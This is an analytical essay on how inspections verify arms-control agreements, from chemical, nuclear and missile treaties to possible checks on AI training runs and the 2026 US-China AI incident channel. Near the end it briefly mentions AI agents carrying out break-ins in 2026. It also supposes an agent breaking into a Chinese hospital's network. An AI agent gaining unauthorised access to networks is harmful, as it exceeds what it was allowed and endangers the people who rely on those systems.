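No government had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW trains inspectors every year to carry one out, but by then 51 of its 193 members had not named a point of entry and 20 had supplied no usable information about visas for inspectors. By contrast, the OPCW carries out routine inspections constantly. Its 2027 budget provides for 241 at chemical industry sites, a number Britain welcomed in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

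The lack of requests may mean that the right deters violations, since a government that wanted to make nerve gas in an undeclared factory would have to expect inspectors there within days. But there would also be no requests if nobody dared to use the right and violators knew it. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. Neither accuser asked for an inspection, which counts against deterrence as the explanation. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia and alluded to an undeclared Russian programme. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) notes that Britain never formally pursued that programme as a breach at the OPCW.

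Fear of failure explains these cases better. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, and the accused may respond with a challenge of its own. If the inspectors find nothing, many governments will treat that as proof of innocence, even though the host had days to remove evidence. The workshop's experts expected a guilty host to refuse entry to any building with obvious evidence in it, because refusing would do it less political damage than being caught. They advised accusers to promise the public no more than a "whiff of cordite", meaning signs of a violation rather than proof.

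Governments also have less confrontational options than a challenge inspection. OPCW teams have gone to Britain, Germany, Malaysia, Ukraine and other countries in response to the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals. A state that invites experts to examine an attack on its own soil avoids most of the risk of a challenge, because the experts don't need access to the suspect's territory. For the same reason, such a visit is a poor substitute for a challenge inspection when the question is what the suspect has in its factories.

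Governments may also see little point in demanding an inspection if the suspect's powerful allies can prevent any penalty afterwards, as was roughly the case with Syria. Those allies are unlikely to block the request itself, because they would need 31 votes.

### Syria

Syria joined the convention in September 2013 under threat of American military strikes, weeks after a sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. A joint OPCW-UN mission took about a year to eliminate Syria's declared stockpile. But by 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks and growing doubts that the declaration was complete.

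Other members could have demanded access by requesting a challenge inspection or by using a stronger right that the Council had created in a 2013 decision on Syria. Under that decision, the OPCW had to inspect any site that a member identified as part of the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General considered the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council could not vote to stop such an inspection.

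No member invoked either right over Syria. Instead, the Director-General and the Syrian government agreed to set up two special teams, one to establish whether attacks had taken place and one to examine Syria's declaration. Trapp suggests that governments considered a formal challenge too politically risky, and that a botched one could have discredited the procedure. He praises the arrangement's flexibility but sees a drawback. The members had never negotiated terms of reference for the teams, whose work depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support.

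The teams still gathered evidence, although Russia, Syria's ally, delayed the consequences. Investigators confirmed attacks, and a separate body set up by the UN Security Council blamed the Syrian air force for dropping sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia then vetoed the extension of that body's mandate. In The Hague, the OPCW's Executive Council considered two rival drafts, one blaming Syria and the other questioning the investigation, and adopted neither. In June 2018, OPCW member states voted, with 82 in favour, to let the organisation identify attackers itself.

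A challenge inspection might have been most useful in April 2018. After a chemical attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites, including the Barzah research centre in Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah five months earlier and seen nothing prohibited. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that the three governments should have asked for an inspection instead of bombing. An inspection could have tested the claim about Barzah in front of the other members, but it could not have punished the attack or discouraged another, as the three governments said they wanted to do.

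Inspectors gained much wider access in Syria after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In January 2026, an OPCW team visited a military base holding items that Syria had never declared, some of which might count as chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026). The OPCW had postponed the visit in 2025 because the area was unsafe. Information from the new authorities made the visit possible. In August 2026, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions. By October, OPCW members had restored the voting rights they took from Syria in 2021. Britain welcomed this in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

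As with the Soviet biological programme, a change of government opened sites that had been closed for years. A challenge inspection might have opened some of them sooner, but only if another government had known which site to name. The right to inspect any site is of limited use to a government that has only 84 hours and doesn't know where in the country to look.

### North Korea refuses a special inspection

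International inspectors once demanded access to suspected sites from an unwilling government. In nuclear verification, the request comes from the IAEA rather than from a rival state. If the agency decides that a state's information and the results of routine inspections are inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may include places that routine inspections don't cover. It must first consult the state, and it needs the state's agreement to enter those places. If the state refuses, the agency's governing board can declare the access essential and urgent, and report continued refusal to the UN Security Council.

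North Korea accepted IAEA inspections in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, in a single operation in 1990. But the chemistry of samples that inspectors took at the Yongbyon plant indicated several operations over several years. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared buildings nearby that appeared to hold nuclear waste, and analysing that waste could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. In February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both buildings. North Korea replied that they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme.

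After seeing the photographs, the board gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March 1993, before the deadline, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on the country to cooperate but imposed no penalty. China, which could have vetoed a stronger text, abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In October 1994 the United States agreed to provide oil and help build two power reactors in return for a freeze at Yongbyon, and the two sides put off the question of North Korea's past plutonium production for several years. The agreement collapsed in 2002 without the agency having inspected the two buildings, which it never did, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

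The request for a special inspection did not establish how much plutonium North Korea had, but it was still useful. Routine sampling had already shown that North Korea's declaration was false, and the refusal persuaded more governments that the country had something to hide. The 1994 freeze also kept the Yongbyon reactor shut for eight years. But North Korea showed that a government could refuse a special inspection and then bargain over the refusal.

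The agency is known to have carried out special inspections only in Romania in 1992, where a new government invited it to examine the previous government's secret work. It considered a special inspection in Syria after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007, but never asked for one. The agency's reluctance resembles that of the chemical convention's members, even though an international civil servant makes the request rather than a hostile government.

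### Complementary access and the agency's work in Iran

The IAEA responded to Iraq and North Korea partly by making non-routine visits more common. The additional protocol, which its board approved in 1997, gives inspectors a right called complementary access. They can go to any place on a declared nuclear site, to uranium mines and to certain related workshops, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at a site. They can also ask to take environmental samples at any other location in the country, and a state that cannot allow this must try to satisfy them at a neighbouring location or by other means. The agency can use complementary access without a board vote or an accusation, and does so well over a hundred times in a typical year.

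The International Atomic Energy Agency's experience in Iran shows that the right to visit undeclared locations is valuable but depends heavily on the government's cooperation. In early 2020, while provisionally applying the additional protocol, Iran refused the agency access to two such locations. The agency's board called on Iran to cooperate that June, and inspectors entered both within about three months. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium that Iran could not credibly explain. The agency did not need a challenge procedure to get in, but Iran had had more than half a year to clean up the sites.

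In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the additional protocol in response to American sanctions. It remained bound by its basic inspection agreement, but it suspended cooperation after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the inspectors left. They later returned to some undamaged facilities. In September, the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections, but Iran abandoned the agreement in November, after UN sanctions returned and the agency's board passed a critical resolution. At the end of 2025, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed enrichment plants and could not locate about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

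### The test-ban treaty requires a vote in favour

Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 copied much of the chemical convention's procedure, but they required a vote to approve an inspection rather than a vote to stop one. Any member may request an inspection of the place where it suspects a nuclear explosion. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve the request within 96 hours. Diplomats called this a "green light", in contrast to the chemical convention's "red light". China wanted approval to be difficult because it feared that the United States would use inspections for spying. The United States preferred inspections to go ahead unless the council stopped them.

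An inspection under the test-ban treaty needs votes in favour, so 22 council members can prevent one by abstaining, whereas 11 abstentions are enough to save an inspection under the chemical convention, which goes ahead unless members vote to block it. A state requesting a test-ban inspection would have evidence that few states requesting a chemical inspection have, because a worldwide network of monitoring stations records the tremors and radioactive gases that explosions produce. The inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for up to 60 days, extendable by 70, because they would be looking for a hole deep underground. The procedure has been used only in exercises. The treaty has not entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

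| Type of inspection | Who may ask | Who may block it | Notice | Area open to inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection, chemical convention | Any member state | 31 of 41 Council members, within 12 hours | At least 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 hours before entry | Any site the accuser names, with managed access |
| Special inspection, IAEA | The agency | The state itself, though the board can demand access | No fixed period, because the agency consults the state first | Places beyond those covered by routine inspections |
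| Complementary access, IAEA | The agency | No vote, but the state may propose alternatives at some places | Usually 24 hours, or 2 hours during a visit to the same site | Nuclear sites and related places, and other locations for samples |
| On-site inspection, test-ban treaty (not in force) | Any member state | 22 of 51 council members, by withholding approval | The state hears of the request within 6 hours, and inspectors arrive within 6 days | Up to 1,000 square kilometres |
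| Quota inspection, New START (expired) | Either party | Neither party | At least 32 hours before arrival | Declared bases and facilities |

### Quota inspections and permanent monitors

Inspections between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have a far longer record than any challenge procedure because neither side had to accuse the other to carry one out. Their treaties gave each side a set number of visits a year to declared sites. The visiting side chose when to go and named the site only after its team had landed, so the host could not prepare one base for show. Using the full quota was normal, whereas requesting a challenge inspection would be exceptional because no government has yet done so.

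The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles. Inspectors first checked each side's declared stocks, then watched nearly 2,700 missiles being destroyed. Each side could also make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185. American negotiators had proposed inspections at any suspected site. For much the same reasons as in the chemical negotiations, they withdrew the proposal once the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept it.

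Visits alone could not show whether the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, had stopped assembling the banned SS-20 missile, because it still assembled the permitted SS-25, which had a very similar first stage. The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the factory and watch its gates day and night. They measured vehicles and railway wagons large enough to carry a missile, X-rayed some of the containers and could have up to eight containers a year opened. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket plant in Magna, Utah. In March 1990 the Soviet side moved three missiles out of Votkinsk before the two governments had agreed how to use the X-ray machine. The United States protested, and the treaty's consultative commission worked out a procedure.

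START I, which limited long-range weapons, was in force from 1994 to 2009. American teams carried out more than 600 inspections under it in Russia and other former Soviet republics, and Russian teams carried out more than 400 in the United States. The treaty also kept American monitors at Votkinsk, where they stayed for 21 years in all. New START, in force from 2011, dropped permanent monitors and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile, and the host would open its nose so they could count the warheads, which it had already covered. The two sides carried out 328 inspections, all before the pandemic halted visits in March 2020.

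Inspections under the INF Treaty and New START could confirm that declarations were correct, but they did little to show that they were complete. Neither treaty let inspectors search undeclared sites, and each side relied mainly on its satellites to monitor those. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, the INF Treaty's inspections had ended 13 years earlier. Even if they had continued, American inspectors could have visited only the sites on the treaty's lists. The two governments argued over the missile in consultations until the United States left the treaty in 2019.

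Quota inspections also lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. In August 2022, when the United States tried to resume inspections under New START, Russia refused, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working there. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty six months later. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, and for the first time since 2011 neither country had a treaty right to inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces.

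## When does inspection build trust, and when does it prevent agreement?

Inspectors can show a government whether another country is keeping an agreement, and the prospect of their visits can discourage that country from cheating. But inspectors also learn things about the host country that have nothing to do with the agreement, and governments have often preferred no agreement to one that let inspectors in.

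### How much should a clean report reassure?

Take a government that is 70% confident that its rival complies. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives its confidence afterwards:

0.70 × C ÷ (0.70 × C + 0.30 × V)

C is the chance that a complying state would produce the evidence, and V is the chance that a violator would. A complying state always sends a reassuring notice, so C is 1. If a violator would send the same notice 95% of the time, V is 0.95 and the government's confidence that the state is complying rises only to about 71%. A clean inspection is stronger evidence. If inspectors would catch a violator half the time, V is 0.5 and confidence rises to about 82%.

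| Evidence | Chance that a violator would produce it | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring notice | 95% | 71% |
| One clean inspection | 50% | 82% |
| Two clean inspections | 25% | 90% |
| Five clean inspections | About 3% | 99% |
| Uncontradicted notice, where satellites would expose nine in ten false ones | 9.5% | 96% |

The inspection figures are calculated as if inspectors never raise a false alarm and each visit is an independent chance to catch a violator, but neither is true of real inspections. If an honest site set off an alarm on 5% of visits, five visits would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. A single alarm would cut the government's confidence that the other side is honest from 70% to 19%, which means about one in five such alarms would be false.

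Visits also stop adding information if they all miss the same thing. If half of all violators cheated at the declared site, where inspectors always find the evidence, and the other half cheated at a secret one, the first clean visit would still raise confidence to 82%, but the next four would leave it there. Inspectors under New START faced this limit because they could visit only listed sites.

The last row of the table shows how much more a notice is worth when the receiver can check it, as with missile launch notices. After an AI incident, victims might provide the check. If a government heard that a rival's AI system had attacked two foreign companies, it could ask its own companies whether they had seen the same attack. A notice of an incident that left no trace outside the laboratory would be worth little more than the one in the first row.

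### When does cheating pay?

Inspectors can also deter a government from cheating before they find anything. Suppose the government gains G from undetected cheating and loses L if inspectors catch it, both compared with complying. If the probability of detection is p, its average gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. Cheating therefore leaves the government worse off on average than complying when p is greater than G/(G + L).

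If the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors need more than a 50% chance of catching the violator. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need more than a 90% chance. That would take at least four independent visits of the kind in the table, which together would catch a violator 94% of the time.

What a violator loses if caught depends on how other governments respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The INF Treaty fits this description fairly well, since the United States stayed in it for five years after accusing Russia of a violation. If a violator expects to lose only a quarter as much from being caught as it would gain from going undetected, the detection probability needed to deter it is 80%, compared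 with 50% when the loss and gain are equal.

The formula also assumes that a violator loses its gain when caught, which may be wrong for AI. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a system provides information but no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model. If the violator keeps the model, inspection deters cheating only when p is greater than G/P, where P is the penalty. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain detection would not deter it. Inspectors would therefore have to be quick as well as thorough. On the figures used earlier, 10,000 chips could complete a run at the threshold in 29 days.

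### Access that reveals too much

Few states have agreed to limit their arms, even though a state could in principle prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle is the risk that this access would also expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war or an arms race.

They built a model in which one state may arm in secret and another monitors it. In each period a secret effort succeeds with probability s. If it hasn't succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability d. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future benefits, a deal can hold only if:

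[s + d(1 − s)] × R ≥ s × A − k

R is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for compliance. A is the advantage of becoming armed, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying to arm. The term in brackets is the chance that a state that cheats loses the reward, either because its new weapons become known or because monitoring exposes the effort first. If s is 10% and d is 50%, that chance is 55%. Monitoring has to be better when arming is quick or the advantage is large.

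This condition sets a minimum level of access, but there is also a maximum. Beyond it, the monitoring state would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Inspections can support an agreement only if the minimum is below the maximum. When the United States objected to the 2001 draft protocol on biological weapons, it in effect claimed that the minimum was not below the maximum.

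In the model, the two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a state that broke the deal would be no better off than if there had never been one, and keeping it would save both sides the cost of an arms race. This result depends on the monitoring state being able to offer enough in return. Daley doubts that a country which expected a lasting monopoly from its lead in AI would agree even to give its rivals warning, and it is hard to think of a concession that would make up for losing that monopoly. Coe and Vaynman also assume that there are no false alarms. They say a modest number would not change the results, but deals become harder to sustain as false alarms multiply, because an honest state may be punished anyway.

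Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security service that guarded him. That service also hid weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to go there. But Iraq had reason to keep them out, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials treated Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

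Observers should have been more careful about treating Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of a violation. If 90% of violators in his position would have obstructed inspectors, but so would 60% of leaders with nothing to hide, then by Bayes' rule the obstruction should have lowered an observer's confidence that he had nothing to hide only from 70% to 61%.

Between the world wars, France wanted any limits on armies and air forces to include inspections, but Britain had weaknesses to hide. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. Ministers feared that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The powers limited large warships, which spies could count without inspectors, but failed to limit land or air forces.

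Negotiators have sometimes reduced the risk. The INF Treaty became possible after the United States settled for narrower inspections than it had first demanded. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals opposed inspectors largely to hide waste and incompetence. Their suspicion is a reason for caution about the evidence in general, because much of it consists of officials' stated reasons for refusing access, and an official who dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always cite secrecy. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents can block agreements only because the inspections that would satisfy them are usually too revealing for the other side to accept.

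An international inspectorate could reduce what rivals learn from inspections by reporting only whether a state complied. But each side would have to trust it to report violations and to keep the other side's spies out, and the UN teams in Iraq failed to keep spies out.

### Missile silos, fermenters and data centres

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make this trade-off worst. It classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which affects how closely inspectors must look. It also classifies them by how widely armed forces and industry use them, which affects how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

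| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Agreements faced few technical obstacles | Warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. Agreements relied on intelligence or tightly restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology. Agreements included intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, spacecraft. Almost no agreements, and the biological convention has no inspectors |

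Spacecraft show how a technology can move between these groups. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for satellite inspections. By the late 1970s engineers were designing civilian craft to approach other satellites, and a vehicle that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites.

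Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the group they call the "dead zone" and expect the obstacles to controlling military AI to be insurmountable. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion about data centres. They left components such as microprocessors out of their 24 cases, so they did not test an agreement that counts chips. They also held monitoring technology constant to isolate the effect of the weapons themselves. Finally, they were considering how to tell a military AI system from a civilian one. Inspectors would not need to do that if a compute threshold applied to every training run, because they would only need to know how large each run was.

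An AI data centre fits two places in the table. Like a missile silo, the building is large, fixed and hard to hide once someone has identified it. The workload is more like the contents of a fermenter, which Daley notes can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Operators can switch chips from answering users to training a model by changing the software. The same chips may also serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, so a record of their use could reveal much about all three. On balance, an agreement to count large data centres would belong near the top of the table, and an agreement on what happens inside them near the bottom right.

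If governments kept military work out of the largest training centres, inspectors there would learn less about the armed forces, much as inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about tanks. But the separate military centres would then be the obvious place to hide a forbidden training run, so the other side would want some assurance about those too. The chemical industry is a partly encouraging precedent. Chemicals are used throughout civilian industry, and states accepted inspections with managed access to protect trade secrets. However, armies had only specialised uses for chemical weapons, while they have many uses for AI, which makes inspection harder to agree on.

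Engineers may also be able to limit what inspectors learn. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that states could eventually verify rules on the use of thousands of chips without revealing models, data or code. They add that many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. If the technologies work, the risk to unrelated secrets that Vaynman and Volpe describe would matter much less.

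### Three inspections or seven?

In the nuclear test-ban talks, both sides accepted inspectors in principle. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

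The two sides haggled over the number of visits. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year, while the United States proposed 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev accepted two or three again in December 1962, partly because he believed an American negotiator had indicated that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied, in a letter published by The American Presidency Project, that the only number the negotiator had mentioned was eight to ten. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven. That April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report on Papers Past, described a Western offer believed to be 30 visits over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

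Science could do little to settle the number of inspections, as an invented example shows. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year, and inspectors visited sites at random and always recognised a test. Three visits would have a 6% chance of catching a single secret test, and seven would have a 14% chance. If five of the tremors were tests, the chances would be 28% and 55%. Under the deterrence condition above, three visits would deter a single test if the Soviet Union stood to lose about 16 times as much as it would gain, and seven would if it stood to lose about six times as much. Seismologists could count the tremors, but they couldn't measure how much the Soviet Union wanted a secret test or feared exposure.

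The governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow. But in July 1963 they needed only 12 days in Moscow to agree to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground until the early 1990s.

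Fear of spying explains some of this history. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the Soviets thought verification without disarmament amounted to espionage, while the Americans thought promises without adequate control were empty. But the Soviet government had already offered three visits, and allowing seven would have exposed only a little more. The final gap also reflected what each leader could persuade his own side to accept; Kennedy, for example, needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty. The two sides still disagreed about inspection procedures as well, so agreeing on the number might not have been enough.

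Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* follows the test-ban debate from the Eisenhower administration to Clinton's. In her account, instruments narrow the range of reasonable opinion, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and some make use of the uncertainty. For example, a country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which weakens the tremor. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions in which this would be easy and treated any possibility of evasion as decisive, while supporters stressed the difficulty of digging the cavity and the other signs that a test might leave. A 1993 article in Science & Global Security, also called *The politics of verification*, went further, arguing that adequate verification of tighter limits was feasible and that several American administrations had been unwilling to face the question of whether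 they wanted to stop testing.

The United States has also accepted much weaker verification when it suited its policy. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) recalls that the Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention although officials had judged throughout the negotiations that it would be hard to verify. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons, so it gave up little by joining, whereas a test ban would have stopped tests that its weapons laboratories wanted. A government's standard for "adequate" verification therefore depends on what it thinks it would lose through restraint, as well as on the danger of cheating.

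### Does better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that these problems interact in AI, so that progress on one can make another worse. His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a compute threshold in advance. Each country would supply records of how its chips were used. From a long series of these records, the other country might work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments, or how quickly its rival could mobilise its computing power. Each country would therefore supply less. Critics in the other country would point to the gaps and demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying.

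AI could speed up this cycle, because software that finds violations in the records may also find secrets. Governments can store records for years, and a host could not take them back, so it would have to consider what future software might extract from them.

The historical evidence is stronger for the separate steps than for the full cycle. Iraq and interwar Britain restricted access because they feared exposure, and opponents of a test ban used doubt to demand more assurance. But during the test-ban talks, the United States reduced its demand from 20 visits to seven. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with making the missile limits of 1972 possible, although Vaynman and Volpe attribute more of the change to missiles becoming easier to distinguish from space rockets. Experience can also reduce fear. The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* reports that three decades of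 inspections helped the United States and Russia accept more intrusive measures under New START.

Better tools can also let inspectors make do with less access. Five independent visits that each catch a violator half the time would all miss the violator about 3% of the time. If new equipment raised the success rate to 80%, two visits would both miss the violator 4% of the time. The host would earn nearly as much trust from two visits as it had from five. It would be better off if those two visits revealed fewer secrets than the five had, and worse off if they revealed more. Improved monitoring can therefore widen the room for agreement, though Daley is right that it can also narrow it.

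Daley proposes that designers aim for "filterability". A monitoring system would separate information about compliance from all other information, and the host could check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley acknowledges that this does not prove the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. He also wants engineers from both sides to test equipment together before negotiators take fixed positions. Seismologists did this for the test-ban treaty of 1996, but their work took two decades.

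His argument is strongest on the pace of change. Once diplomats had agreed how to inspect a missile factory, the procedure stayed useful for years. A fixed compute threshold would go out of date as algorithms improved, and developers can add some capabilities after training by letting a model compute longer when it answers. Negotiators would have to revise the threshold repeatedly, and perhaps the inspections too. Each revision would give opponents another chance to ask for more assurance or offer less access.

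### What can five treaties prove?

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) concluded that verification is essential. They compared the IAEA, the START treaties, the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states that coordinates controls on exports of arms and dual-use goods. They described each one's purpose, powers and governance, and a case in which a state apparently broke the rules. They credited inspections with a crucial part in the success of the nuclear, chemical and START arrangements, and blamed the lack of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention's failure to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme.

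The Soviet programme supports their conclusion, but the other cases are less clear. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining a convention with strong inspection rights. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, when Iran was already under IAEA inspection. Wasil and colleagues list challenge inspections among the powers that made the arrangements effective, but no government had ever requested one from the OPCW, so any benefit must have come from deterrence, which their comparison cannot measure. Wassenaar has no inspectors either, but they see its main problem as Russia's ability to block updates to the control lists, which inspectors would not solve.

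The choice of cases also limits what the comparison can show. All five arrangements came into being, so the comparison leaves out talks that collapsed over inspections, such as those on a complete test ban in 1963. It also leaves out agreements that worked for years without inspectors, such as the naval treaties of the 1920s and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of inspectors from that of the technology. Biological weapons work, for example, is easier to hide than a missile base and might have gone undetected even with inspectors.

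A 2026 book by Vaynman suggests that adversaries choose between light and intensive monitoring partly because of their history. During political uncertainty, states that had relied on informal understandings tend to add lightly monitored agreements as a hedge, while states that had expected deception are more likely to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Intensive verification is therefore not always essential to arms control. The case for calling it essential is stronger for secret training runs, because outsiders can see little of them and the gain from cheating could be large.

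## What do today's arrangements on AI provide?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a communication line for warnings, but neither may inspect the other's data centres. The other arrangements are a European treaty on human rights and a few voluntary commitments by American companies. Two break-ins in the summer of 2026 by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) provide a rough test of all these arrangements. The value of each arrangement depends largely on what the other side could check for itself.

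### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would begin talks on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that, before the presidents met again in Washington in September, American officials also proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security.

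Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
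|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, and Beijing said separately that it valued Washington's use of the term, according to NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*. The difference would matter only if one side later argued that the agreement did not cover a less capable system. The fact sheet leaves some room for that argument because it uses the new term to describe "the applicable emerging technologies", as quoted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China*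 (2026).

The larger gaps are the same in both accounts. Neither government defined what counts as an incident, named an office to run the channel or set a deadline for reporting. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. The two governments agreed to establish the channel, but neither account includes a duty to use it, so a government that did not report an incident would not be breaking the agreement.

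Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue. They set it up within their trade talks and have held a first session, according to the Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Someone else will presumably have to answer any alert that arrives at night.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different ideas of what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, suggested one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would produce earlier and more frequent warnings, but a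 rival would learn something about an American or Chinese company's weaknesses from each one. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protected such information.

Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, and Washington sent a warning. Chinese engineers could confirm the break-in from the hospital's own logs, but they could not confirm that it was an accident, since a government that had ordered an attack could send the same warning. The main evidence would be the agent's instructions and the record of what it did before it reached the hospital. That evidence would be on the company's computers in the United States, and neither government's account gives Chinese officials a right to see it.

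The warning would still be useful, because the hospital could disconnect the affected machines. Beijing would also have less reason to suspect an attack if it heard from Washington within the hour than if it traced the agent to an American company a week later.

### What followed in November

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, which is slightly more specific than the September wording. If both countries used similar tests, each could interpret the other's results more easily, but would still have to take the other's word that a developer had run the tests and reported the results honestly.

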